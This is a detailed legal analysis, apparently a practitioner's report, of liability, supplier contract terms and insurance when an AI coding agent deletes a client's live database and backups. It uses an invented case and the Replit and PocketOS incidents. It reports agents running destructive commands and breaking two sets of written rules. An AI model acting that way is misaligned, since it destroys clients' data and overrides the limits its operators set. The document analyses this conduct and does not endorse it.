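To decide whether a contractor took reasonable care, courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party is careless if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

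Suppose that an isolated backup, which the agent's login cannot reach, would cost the hypothetical contractor $20,000 a year. A deletion would then cost the client $100,000 instead of $4 million. Because the backup saves $3.9 million per deletion, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of a deletion is more than about 0.5%, or one in 200. No one has reliable figures for that chance, but a firm that lets an agent run commands on a live database every day would struggle to persuade a judge that it is below 0.5%. Restricting the agent's permissions costs even less, often only an hour of an engineer's time.

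Other precautions need more judgement. A reasonable contractor tests an agent on a copy of the system before using it on the real one, and tests it again when the tool supplier changes the underlying model, since a new model may behave differently under the same instructions. An engineer who approves hundreds of commands an hour is not meaningfully supervising the agent. Written instructions in the agent's prompt give little protection by themselves, since the PocketOS agent broke two sets of rules.

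Contractors may point out that their competitors take the same risks, which is evidence of reasonable care but does not decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, yet the court found the tugs unseaworthy, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. English courts give more weight to professional practice but will reject one that has no logical basis.

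Courts judge the contractor by what it should have known at the time. In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed in 1947 after an anaesthetic became contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. Nobody knew then that this could happen, and Lord Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". Since the Replit and PocketOS deletions, a contractor can hardly claim it didn't know that an AI agent could cause such damage, and a client's expert could cite Cyera's count of incidents.

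These incidents also bear on gross negligence, because an engineer who has read about PocketOS and still gives an agent a token with unrestricted permissions has disregarded a known danger. A single oversight by an otherwise careful firm will still usually count as ordinary negligence.

### Accidents that happen despite care

Some agents will delete data even though the contractor did everything a careful firm would do, because AI models behave unpredictably and no affordable amount of testing covers every situation. The client's negligence claim then fails, just as a patient's claim fails against a doctor who reasonably relied on a faulty AI tool. The client bears the loss although it did nothing wrong and had less control over the agent than the contractor did. People who object to this result often prefer strict liability, under which the party running the agent pays whether or not it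 was careless.

One reply is that careful contractors should cause few large losses of this kind. The agent may be unpredictable, but the contractor decides what it can delete and where the backups are kept. If a contractor with an isolated backup still has one deletion in 200 years of service, and each deletion costs the client $100,000, the uncompensated loss averages $500 a year, which is small beside a $500,000 fee. The reply is weaker for harm that a backup cannot undo. An agent may send wrong invoices to thousands of customers, or alter records so subtly that the errors spread into every backup before anyone notices.

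Courts can also infer carelessness when a client cannot explain what went wrong. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window on to a passer-by, and the court inferred carelessness because barrels do not normally fall out of windows if handled properly. A client could argue that live databases and their backups do not normally vanish together if the firm in charge takes care. The contractor would then need to give an innocent explanation, so it has a reason to keep good logs. Judges may hesitate to draw the inference while agents are new and nobody knows how often they fail when used carefully.

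The other reply is that business clients can choose strict liability by asking the contractor to promise a result, such as a recent and working backup. This is a good answer for a large company with lawyers, but a small client that signs a freelancer's letter probably never considered doing so.

### Several causes, and the client's own fault

A deletion usually has more than one cause. For example, the contractor may have given the agent too much access, the cloud host may have destroyed the backups on a single command, and the client may have kept no copy elsewhere. The other causes usually do not defeat the client's claim against the contractor, because a careless act can be a cause of loss without being the only one. The contractor and the host may then dispute how much each should pay.

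The test of what would otherwise have happened fails if nobody can separate the causes. For example, the contractor's agent and another agent run by the client's own staff might both corrupt order records over several weeks until the database became useless. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker fell ill after breathing dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. The House of Lords, then the highest English court, held that he needed to prove only that the wrongful dust had materially contributed to the disease. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on AI harms applies this doctrine to damage where an AI system was one of several causes. The client would still face some uncertainty, because English courts have used the doctrine mostly for illness and injury and seldom for commercial loss.

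The Legal Statement also covers contributory negligence, under which a court reduces the damages of a claimant who was partly at fault. A client without backups is most like a car passenger without a seat belt, who did not cause the crash but made its effects worse. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), the Court of Appeal suggested reducing damages by 25% if a belt would have prevented the injuries entirely and by 15% if it would have made them less severe.

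In the invented case, the client would have lost only $1 million if it had kept an independent copy, so not having one added $3 million. If the court takes 25% off that part, the claim falls by $750,000 to $3.25 million. With a 60% chance of proving carelessness, the claim is worth $1.95 million on average, before legal costs and any limit on liability. A contractor could argue for a larger reduction if it had warned the client to keep its own copy. If the client had paid the contractor to handle backups, the court might make no reduction, because it was reasonable for the client to rely on the firm it had hired.

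The reduction matters much less if a cap applies. Suppose the contract excludes lost profit and customer claims, so that only $750,000 of the loss remains. Even a 25% reduction of that whole amount leaves $562,500, still above the $500,000 cap. The client recovers $500,000, the same as if it had not been at fault, provided that the court makes the reduction before applying the cap. That order is the natural one, since a cap limits what the contractor owes and the client's fault helps determine that amount.

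Under *Forsikringsaktieselskapet Vesta v Butcher* (1988), an English court can reduce a contract claim for the client's own fault if the contractor broke a duty of care that it also owed in tort, but not if it broke a strict promise of a result. A client that was promised a restorable backup therefore keeps its full claim even if it was careless about its own copies, which is another reason to ask for that promise.

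American states differ more widely. California reduces a negligence claim by the claimant's share of the fault, however large. Georgia does the same but gives nothing to a claimant who was at least 50% responsible. That limit may matter to Delta, because CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame its long recovery on outdated systems and its refusal of their help, and two rival airlines were almost back to normal within three days. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, any contributing fault normally defeats the claim. A client that kept no backups could therefore lose its whole negligence claim in those states, while in England the same failing would reduce its damages by a quarter of the avoidable loss.

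### Customers and other outsiders

The deletion also harms people who have no contract with the contractor. In the invented case, the client's customers can claim the $1 million it owes them under their contracts, and the client can try to recover that money from the contractor. If the client's contract with the contractor excludes customer claims, the client bears the cost. Aegis was in this position when it tried to recover from UKG what the employees' class actions had cost it.

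The client's customers might prefer to sue the contractor directly, especially if the client is insolvent. The liability cap in the client's contract would not normally bind them, since they never agreed to it. But like the client, they would have difficulty recovering purely financial loss, and their weaker relationship with the contractor would make it harder. They usually cannot rely on the client's contract either. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets outsiders in England enforce a term meant for their benefit, but IT contracts routinely exclude the Act.

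Two California decisions show when a court might let people outside a contract sue for lost business. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a county hired a contractor to renovate premises that a restaurant rented at an airport, and the restaurant lost business when the work ran late. The state's Supreme Court let the restaurant sue the contractor, largely because the work was meant to affect that particular tenant. In 2019 the same court refused to let local businesses claim for trade lost after a large gas leak near Los Angeles, because there was no sensible way to limit who could claim. If a contractor builds an ordering system for one named wholesaler to use, the wholesaler resembles the restaurant, while thousands of shoppers who could not place orders resemble the businesses near the leak.

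After the CrowdStrike outage, airline passengers sued the company directly for negligence and public nuisance, seeking the cost of new flights, hotels, car rides and missed work. The US District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) dismissed the case in June 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) explains that the federal Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating airlines' fares and services, overrode the claims. The judge reasoned that software vendors who were liable to passengers would charge airlines more. On 20 May 2026, three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, 2026).

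The decision is a poor guide to other industries because it depends on a statute about airlines. A more instructive case arose from the same outage. Some passengers sued Delta, which had sold them their tickets, for refusing full refunds, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Atlanta allowed the proposed class action to proceed.

Customers have a much better direct claim in the UK and the EU if the agent destroyed their personal data. Under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an individual who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation from the client, as the business that decides how to use the data, or from the contractor, as the firm that handles it on the client's behalf. The contractor has its own duty to keep the data secure, including being able to restore access promptly after an incident. If its agent wipes customers' records and their only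 backups, that is strong evidence that the contractor breached this duty. If both firms are responsible, the individual can recover the full amount from either, and the one that pays can then seek the other's share. Each person's loss from a missing order history will usually be small, and companies have no such claim, so the contractor would still be liable for most of the $1 million only through a claim by the client.

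## Claims against the suppliers of the tool and the model

In the invented case, the contractor owes the client $500,000 under the liability cap. Once it has paid, it will want to recover the money from the tool supplier, the model provider or the cloud host. Contractors usually recover very little, because their rights against these companies depend on terms the companies wrote.

The contractor's main option is to sue the supplier for breach of contract and claim the payment to its client as its own loss. A contractor that settled with its client need not always prove that it would have lost in court. In the English case *Biggin v Permanite* (1951), a merchant resold a manufacturer's defective adhesive to the Dutch government and settled the government's claim. The Court of Appeal accepted that a reasonable settlement could set the amount the manufacturer owed the merchant.

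The contractor can also seek a contribution, which is a share of the payment from someone else who is liable for the same damage. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows this even if the contractor is liable in contract and the supplier in tort. But the supplier must be liable to the client, and a term in the contractor's own agreement can exclude contribution. New York's highest court held in 1987 that a party liable only for financial loss from a breach of contract cannot claim a contribution.

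### Four suppliers' terms

Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that Cursor, the coding assistant in the PocketOS deletion, was renamed Grok Build but kept the agent software that made it popular. Its maker Anysphere's contract for businesses, the *Master Services Agreement*, appears under the new name and is undated.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are also undated, but ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to online terms, listed them in May 2026 as effective from 17 June 2025. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular features to a general Services Agreement. ConductAtlas dates the current version of that agreement to 1 January 2026. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) was in force three months before the PocketOS deletion.

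| | Anysphere | Anthropic | OpenAI | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Undated, online after the November 2026 renaming | 17 June 2025, as recorded in May 2026 | Agreement 1 January 2026; service terms 13 November 2026 | 29 January 2026 |
| Promise of quality | Works substantially as documented | None, "as is" | Works materially as documented* | No knowingly harmful code, otherwise "as is" |
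| Cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Excluded losses | Indirect loss; lost data, revenue and profit, even if direct | Indirect loss, including lost profit and data | Indirect loss, including lost profit | Indirect loss; lost profit; loss or recovery of data |
| Effect of gross negligence | Lifts the cap only | No exception | Lifts the cap and the exclusions* | Lifts the cap and the exclusions |
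| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's responsibility | "Solely responsible" for code that runs automatically | "All activity under its account" | Agents' actions on its behalf, and oversight of them | Its users' acts, and its own backups |

*These two entries rely on the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, which the January 2026 version replaced. ConductAtlas quotes the newer version's exception to the cap, which still covers gross negligence.*

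None of the indemnities covers the loss when an agent deletes data. They apply when an outsider sues the customer, for example because the AI's code copied the outsider's work. Railway's indemnity covers only American patents, copyrights, trademarks and trade secrets. Suppliers have a reason to cover copying but not deletion, since they chose the training data but don't control which passwords a customer gives an agent.

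OpenAI has the most explicit clause on agents. It covers agents the company calls dots and "related agentic features", and it makes the customer responsible for setting limits and reviewing actions. It is unclear whether the clause applies to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own section on software licences. Anthropic's clause on account activity is older in style and better suited to a shared password than to an autonomous agent, but its plain words cover an agent working under the contractor's account.

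### What the contractor could allege

Under Anysphere's agreement, the contractor has a claim if the product did not work substantially as its documentation describes. Suppose the documentation says the agent asks before running a command, and the agent deleted the database. If the contractor had turned on automatic execution, it accepted "all risks" of the feature, expressly including system outages and data loss. If the feature was off and an engineer approved the command, Anysphere will point to the clause that makes the customer responsible for evaluating the AI's suggestions. The contractor's claim is strongest if the approval step malfunctioned.

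Anthropic promises nothing about how well its models or tools work, so a contractor that used Claude Code would probably have to prove negligence to recover from Anthropic. Anthropic's liability cap and exclusions expressly apply to claims for negligence and strict product liability.

A claim against the host is more promising if one command could destroy a volume immediately, as it could at Railway before its change. But Railway's enterprise customers agree to keep their own backups and not to use the service as their only data store. If Railway fails to maintain reasonable safeguards and does not fix this, the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" is to end the contract. Railway's *Terms of Service*, which cover its ordinary plans, also cap damages.

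Proving gross negligence would help most under OpenAI's and Railway's terms, because it lifts both the cap and the exclusions. Under Anysphere's agreement, the exclusion of lost data would still apply. In the invented case, the capped payment of $500,000 goes toward $400,000 of restoration work and $350,000 of re-created records. If the payment is divided in proportion to those losses, about $267,000 relates to restoration and about $233,000 to lost data. The contractor could then recover at most $267,000 from Anysphere, even after proving gross negligence, and Anysphere would argue that the exclusion also covers the restoration work because that work resulted from lost data.

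The liability cap in Anthropic's terms has no exception for gross negligence, but California law governs the terms for American customers, and the state's courts do not let a party contract out of liability for gross negligence. For customers in the UK and the European Economic Area, Irish law governs the terms and disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin, so an English contractor cannot simply ask a judge to test the cap under the Unfair Contract Terms Act. The Act overrides a choice of foreign law made wholly or mainly to avoid it, but that purpose would be hard to prove against a supplier whose European company is Irish.

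### Twelve thousand dollars

If the contractor paid its tool supplier $12,000 in the year before the deletion, a cap of 12 months' fees limits its recovery to $12,000, or 2.4% of the $500,000 it paid the client. Unless it has insurance, it pays the other $488,000 itself. To recover the full $500,000, it would have had to pay the supplier $500,000 that year, which is everything the client pays the contractor.

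Even the $12,000 is optimistic, because a dispute about why an agent ran a command needs expert evidence that could easily cost more. A freelancer without a master agreement is in a worse position, because Anysphere's *Terms of Service* apply instead. A version from before September 2026 limits the company's liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so a freelancer paying $40 a month could recover at most $240. The version of 3 September 2026 still leaves users "bearing all risks" of the AI's suggestions, according to ConductAtlas.

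The model provider may have no contract with the contractor. If the contractor uses Anysphere's product with another company's model, that company sells to Anysphere, not to the contractor. Anysphere's agreement disclaims warranties on behalf of its outside model and hosting providers, but its liability cap covers only Anysphere and its affiliates, which include SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. A contractor whose agent ran on Grok would therefore have a single capped claim against both companies. The cap would not limit a negligence claim against an outside provider such as Anthropic, but the contractor would still have to establish that the provider owed it a duty to prevent financial loss.

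### When the supplier claims from the contractor

These contracts also require customers to indemnify suppliers. An enterprise customer of Railway must cover Railway's losses from third-party claims that result from the negligence of the customer or its users, and the liability cap does not limit this duty. The client, which has recovered only $500,000 of its $4 million loss, might sue Railway for part of the rest. If the contractor holds the Railway account, Railway could then demand that the contractor pay. The $500,000 cap in the contractor's agreement with the client would not protect the contractor against Railway.

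The contractor would have a defence, because American courts generally do not read an indemnity as covering the protected party's own negligence unless the wording is clear. But the contractor might also have broken Railway's terms by hosting the client's system. The enterprise agreement limits use to the customer's internal benefit and forbids using the platform to process other companies' work, which is known as running a service bureau. A contractor that runs clients' systems on its own account should get Railway's written consent.

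The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement created a similar risk for contractors that build software on its models, because it required them to cover third-party claims related to their applications. Anthropic's terms are narrower, requiring customers to cover claims about the data they supply and about uses that break its rules.

It is simpler for the client to hold the accounts. Both Anysphere and Railway let a customer authorise its contractors as users, so the contractor can work under the client's licence. The client can then claim directly against the supplier, but only up to the fees it paid, and it becomes responsible to the supplier for whatever the contractor's agent does. A client that does this needs a clause in the master agreement keeping the contractor responsible for the agent.

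### Passing the client's conditions down the chain

A contractor can protect itself with flow-down terms, which make its supplier accept the conditions that the client imposed on the contractor. If the client requires notice of lost data within 24 hours, the contractor would require its tool supplier to report a fault sooner, perhaps within 12. If the contractor accepts a $2 million cap for data loss, the supplier would accept the same cap for data loss caused by its product. The two contracts also have to use the same definitions, or the contractor may owe money for an "AI incident" that its supplier's contract does not cover.

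A contractor may have less time to sue a supplier than a client has to sue the contractor. Anysphere's terms give customers one year from the event to bring a claim under US federal law and two years under state law, while an English client normally has six years. If the client sues in the third year, the contractor's claim against Anysphere has probably expired.

Different courts or arbitrators would also hear the disputes. Anysphere's terms send them to courts in two Texas counties, while Anthropic's require arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin, depending on where the customer is based. A London court could find that the agent did something no competent firm would allow, and a Texas judge could then find that the product worked as documented. Both findings could be correct, and the contractor would lose both cases.

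Suppliers can also change their terms during the client's contract. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them, and Anysphere promises at least 30 days' notice of changes it judges to materially affect the customer. A contractor that makes a three-year promise to its client might have matching supplier terms for only part of that time.

Anysphere's agreement gives priority to the order form, so a large customer can negotiate a higher cap there. A contractor spending $12,000 a year has little bargaining power. If one such customer in 200 lost a database each year (the break-even rate from the earlier backup example), reimbursing each $500,000 loss in full would cost the supplier an average of $2,500 per customer per year, or 21% of the fee. The supplier would also have to investigate how each customer had set up its agent and backups. If a new model had a dangerous fault,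 many customers could claim in the same week, so the average would understate the risk.

A supplier could offer this protection for an extra fee to contractors that accept restrictions on what the agent may delete. Without such an offer, a small contractor has to limit what it promises the client. It can keep its liability cap within its insurance cover, disclose the tool supplier's terms before signing, and avoid promising that the supplier will cooperate in any investigation.

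### Product liability in the EU

Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if the victim has no contract with it and cannot prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. A manufacturer cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract, so the caps in the table would not protect it. Software already on the market stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification can bring it under the new ones.

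The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data only if the data is "not used for professional purposes", which excludes the order database of the client in the invented case. This exclusion is stricter than the one for physical property, which applies only if the owner uses the property exclusively for professional purposes. The directive can therefore cover damage to a laptop that someone uses for both work and family matters, but not damage to data used for both.

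The directive also gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, so a company cannot claim for its own loss. A sole trader is a natural person, but the claim would still fail because the data is used for professional purposes. The directive does not cover purely financial loss either, so it does not help the contractor, whose loss is a debt to the client. It therefore shifts none of the $4 million to the suppliers.

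People whose private data the client's system holds can have their own claim against the maker of a defective agent. If a defective agent wipes a photo storage service and its backups, for example, a customer who loses family photographs can claim the cost of restoring them and other material loss that follows. The customer will find it hard to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, and that the contractor had not simply given a sound product too much access.

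If the storage company pays its customers first, it may be able to take over their claims, because the directive allows a person to enforce a right acquired from an injured person by law or contract. A contractor that sells an agent under its own name counts as the agent's manufacturer. After it pays customers, a contractual cap could still limit how much it recovers from the company that supplied a faulty component, because the rule against limiting liability protects only the injured person.

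The UK has not adopted the directive. Under its Consumer Protection Act 1987, a claimant can recover for damaged property only if the property is of a kind ordinarily meant for private use and the claimant mainly used it that way. That excludes a business's order database even if a court accepts that software is a product and data is property.

### Product liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and a business can sue under it. The client has more to gain from it than the contractor, because the client never agreed to the tool supplier's liability cap. The client would have to persuade a court that the agent is a product, that it was defective, and that the loss is more than purely financial.

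The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the contents of a book on wild mushrooms were not a product, but suggested in passing that software which fails to do its job might be. Another federal appeals court held in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) that a tool for estimating whether defendants would reoffend was not a product under New Jersey law.

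Recent cases about consumer apps favour claimants more. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbots her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. By that reasoning, a court could examine the design of an agent that can delete a live database without a forced pause. A standard agent that thousands of customers download also looks more like a product than a custom system does. But the Florida case concerned a death, for which tort law readily compensates, and the ruling decided only whether the claims could continue.

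The larger obstacle is the rule against recovering purely financial loss in tort. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines on oil tankers had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer cannot recover in tort when a product damages only itself, because the buyer has lost the benefit of its bargain and can protect itself by contract. Most states follow similar reasoning. Tort claims for damage to other property are still allowed, and under the 1998 restatement they also cover financial loss that follows from such damage.

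The client would argue that its database is "other property", since it never bought the agent and the damage was not to the agent itself. If the court agreed, the client could also claim its lost profit. The argument depends on whether careless deletion counts as damage to property, which is unsettled. The same uncertainty limits an ordinary negligence claim.

After the contractor's payment, the client in the invented case still has a loss of $3.5 million. If it had an even chance on each of the three points, and the points were independent, it would win one time in eight. Its claim would then be worth $437,500 on average before legal costs, far more than the contractor's capped claim for $12,000. A tool supplier therefore risks a larger loss from the client's claim than from its own customer's, although the client would have to spend heavily on a case it would probably lose.

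### What model developers owe in English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement applies the foreseeability test for an AI system's autonomous acts to developers as well as to the businesses that deploy their systems. For a general-purpose model, which other companies adapt to many tasks, foreseeability depends on how the developer sells it. A developer could argue that it was unforeseeable that a model sold for translation would wipe a company's records, but after the Replit and PocketOS deletions, that argument would be hard to make for a model promoted for coding agents.

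Foreseeability alone does not create a duty to protect strangers from financial loss. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), an investor bought a company's shares in reliance on its audited accounts, which were wrong. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the investor no duty, because they had not prepared the accounts for that purpose. A model developer is even further from the client, because it does not know the client's name, the contractor's task or the passwords the agent can reach. It also tells customers in its terms to check the output. Anthropic or OpenAI could argue on these facts that it had assumed no responsibility to the client.

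The client has a stronger claim if the developer adapted the model for this contractor's work, gave the client its own assurances about safety, or knew that a particular version was running destructive commands against instructions and kept selling it without a warning. Continuing to sell it that way is good evidence of carelessness, though the client would still have to establish a duty. The duty is much easier to establish if an agent's error injures someone, for example by disabling hospital equipment, because the harm is physical.

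The same obstacle applies to the contractor's claim for a contribution. If the developer owed the client no duty, the contractor cannot make the developer share the $500,000, however badly the model behaved.

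## The insurance contractors and clients already hold

A contractor that owes its client $500,000 and can recover at most $12,000 from its tool supplier will usually try to claim the rest from its insurer. Insurers have begun to sell policies written for AI agents, but most firms hold older kinds of insurance. The contractor normally has errors and omissions insurance, the client may have a cyber policy, and both probably have general liability insurance. Each insurer pays only if the event specified in its policy, called the trigger, has occurred.

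### The contractor's errors and omissions policy

Errors and omissions insurance, which British firms usually call professional indemnity insurance, covers a professional or technology firm against claims that its work was faulty. Under a specimen policy from Corvus, a cyber insurer, the insurer pays damages and defence costs when a claim is made over a "wrongful act" in the firm's technology or professional services. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that most such policies are written on the assumption that a human makes the decisions, and may not clearly cover a system that acted without direct human input. A contractor can often respond that an engineer made the error by giving the agent too much access.

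The date of the claim matters as well as the date of the deletion, because the Corvus policy covers only claims first made and reported during the policy period. If an agent deletes a database in March, the insurer adds an AI exclusion at the July renewal, and the client claims in October, the July policy applies, including its exclusion. Many policies let a firm report circumstances that may lead to a claim, so that a later claim falls under the policy in force when the firm reported them. A contractor should therefore tell its insurer about a deletion within days, even if the client has not yet asked for money.

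The Corvus policy does not cover refunded fees or the contractor's cost of redoing its own work. The insurer owes nothing if the contractor's engineers carry out the $400,000 restoration themselves, but the same work counts as damages if the client hires another firm and claims the bill from the contractor.

Many liability policies also exclude liability assumed by contract, unless the firm would have owed the money without the contract. Insurers use this exclusion to avoid paying for generous promises that a firm made to win business. A contractor that promised a backup no more than 24 hours old owes $3.9 million even if it was careful, so the insurer can argue that the debt comes only from the promise. The contractor may therefore have no cover for the promise its client can most easily enforce. American insurers can also argue that, under the economic loss rule, the client would have had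 no claim for financial loss without a contract. Read that broadly, the exclusion would remove most of the cover an IT firm buys the policy for, and courts resist readings that leave a policy covering almost nothing.

Some policies for technology firms expressly cover liability that a firm accepts by contract. At-Bay's *Tech E&O Insurance* advertises cover for breach of contract beyond what the firm would owe without a contract, with no exclusion for warranties, guarantees or consequential damages. Embroker's *Technology E&O and Cyber Insurance Coverage Part* (2023) covers another party's liability that the firm has agreed to take on in an indemnity.

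### The four-million-dollar claim with insurance

Suppose the contractor in the invented case can raise $600,000 from savings and loans and has an errors and omissions policy. The insurer will pay at most $2 million, the policy's limit, and the contractor pays the first $50,000 of a loss, called the retention. An AI exclusion is a clause that removes coverage for claims connected with AI.

| Contractor owes | AI exclusion | Insurer pays | Contractor pays | Client collects |
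|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 (capped) | No | $450,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| $4,000,000 (no cap) | No | $2,000,000 | $600,000 | $2,600,000 |
| $500,000 (capped) | Yes | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $4,000,000 (no cap) | Yes | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |

The insurer pays $2 million of the $4 million judgment, and the contractor owes the other $2 million. The contractor can raise only $600,000, so the client does not recover the remaining $1.4 million and the contractor is probably insolvent.

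Under the liability cap, the AI exclusion costs the contractor $450,000 and the client nothing, provided that the contractor can pay. Without the cap, the exclusion costs the client $2 million. A client that has negotiated a high cap or no cap therefore has the most reason to read the contractor's insurance policy. A client that defeats a cap by proving wilful misconduct may also lose the benefit of the insurance, because insurers do not normally cover deliberate wrongdoing.

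Under the Corvus policy, defence costs reduce the limit. If the insurer spends $400,000 on lawyers and experts, only $1.6 million remains for the $4 million judgment, and the client collects about $2.2 million. According to Ropes & Gray, some insurers also cap payments on AI-related claims at a sub-limit, which is lower than the policy's full limit. With a $250,000 sub-limit, the client would collect $850,000.

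An agent's error can also recur across clients. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London insurance market, expects disputes about whether a repeated AI error is one claim or many, according to a summary of its report by Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of Slaughter and May. If a faulty agent harms twenty small clients and the contractor owes each of them $40,000, the insurer pays nothing on separate claims because each is below the $50,000 retention. It pays $750,000 if the losses count as a single $800,000 claim.

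### The client's cyber policy

The client can claim on its own cyber policy without proving that the contractor was at fault. But these policies usually pay out after a security breach or a leak of personal data, and an agent that deletes records with a valid password has probably caused neither. Many insurers sell additional cover for system failure, meaning an unplanned outage without an attack. Corvus sells separate cover for failures of the client's own systems and those of an outside provider.

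Under the Corvus policy, a system failure has to come from a listed cause, such as "administrative error". In the client's systems, administrative error means an error by one of the client's employees or senior managers, and the policy defines an employee as a natural person. In a provider's systems, it means an error by one of the provider's employees. An AI agent is not an employee or senior manager, so the client would have to identify a person's mistake, much as it would in an English negligence claim. The obvious candidate is the engineer's decision to give the agent one login for both the live database and its backups.

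That engineer's mistake may still fall outside both definitions if the client operates the order system itself, because the engineer is not the client's employee and the mistake did not occur in the contractor's own system. For a provider's systems, the policy also covers "unintentional damage or destruction", which may fit an agent's deletion better. A client whose contractors use agents should ask the insurer to name errors by contractors and their software as a covered cause.

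If the policy applies, it can cover lost profit after a waiting period, often several hours, and the cost of restoring and re-creating data. Money the client owes to others does not count as lost income, so the $1 million due to the client's customers falls outside this cover, and at most $3 million of the $4 million loss qualifies. With a $2 million limit and a $100,000 retention, the insurer pays $2 million. The contractor pays its capped $500,000, so the client recovers $2.5 million and bears $1.5 million.

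### When the client's insurer sues the contractor

After paying, the client's insurer can take over the client's right to sue the contractor, which is called subrogation. The insurer gets no better claim than the client had, so the $500,000 cap applies to it too, and the insurer and client may compete for that money. Many American states follow a "made whole" rule, which puts the client first until it has recovered its full loss, though the policy can often change that order. In the English case *Lord Napier and Ettrick v Hunter* (1993), the House of Lords held that money recovered goes first to the loss above the policy limit, then to the insurer and last to the insured's retention. In that order, the client would keep the whole $500,000 because its loss above the policy limit is $900,000.

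Subrogation matters more if no cap applies to the contractor's liability. The client's insurer can then claim its $2 million from the contractor, and the contractor's own insurer may have to pay. This moves the loss from one insurer to another, with legal costs on both sides. The contractor's insurer takes over the claim against the tool supplier, but that claim is still capped at $12,000.

The parties can prevent such lawsuits with a waiver of subrogation, in which the client gives up claims against the contractor for losses that the client's own insurance covers. Building contracts often contain one. The waiver binds the insurer because the insurer can take over only the rights the client still has. Many policies allow a waiver that the client signed before the loss, but a client that waives its rights after a deletion may lose its cover.

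The waiver's wording determines how much the client gives up. If the client waives claims only "to the extent that its insurer pays", it can still pursue the contractor for its retention, the $900,000 above the limit and the $1 million owed to customers, subject to the cap. If it waives all claims arising from an insured event, it may lose those claims too. Some clients also ask the contractor to name them as an insured party on its errors and omissions policy. This can leave the client's own claim against the contractor uncovered, since many policies exclude claims by one insured party against another.

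### General liability and the January 2026 forms

General liability insurance covers claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Most American insurers build on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. That wording covers damage to tangible property, which it defines to exclude electronic data. It also excludes claims over lost or corrupted data. The insurer would therefore owe nothing for the deleted order database, whether or not the policy mentions AI.

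ISO began to address data in its definitions after courts had started to disagree about how to treat it. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal judge in Arizona held that a power cut that wiped a distributor's computer programming had caused "physical damage" under a property policy. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. ISO also publishes a policy for lost data, which firms have to buy separately. PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015) gives the example of a café customer who mistakes someone's laptop for their own and deletes files. Because the policy covers accidents that involve no hacker, it comes closer to covering an agent's deletion than much cyber cover does.

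In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional endorsements (additions that change a policy), which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a firm's products and finished work. All three define generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code, so a coding agent meets this definition.

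These forms make little difference to a client that loses a database, because general liability insurers already excluded that loss. They matter when an agent causes physical harm. If a contractor's agent changes the temperature settings in a cold store and the food spoils, the insurer might have paid under the old wording but can refuse under CG 40 47.

### Silent cover and how it is ending

Silent cover is insurance that applies only because a policy neither mentions nor excludes a risk. In the invented case, the $2 million is silent cover if the contractor's policy has no wording on AI. Such cover helps the contractor, but the insurer has taken on a risk it never priced, and the contractor cannot be sure of payment until the insurer accepts a claim.

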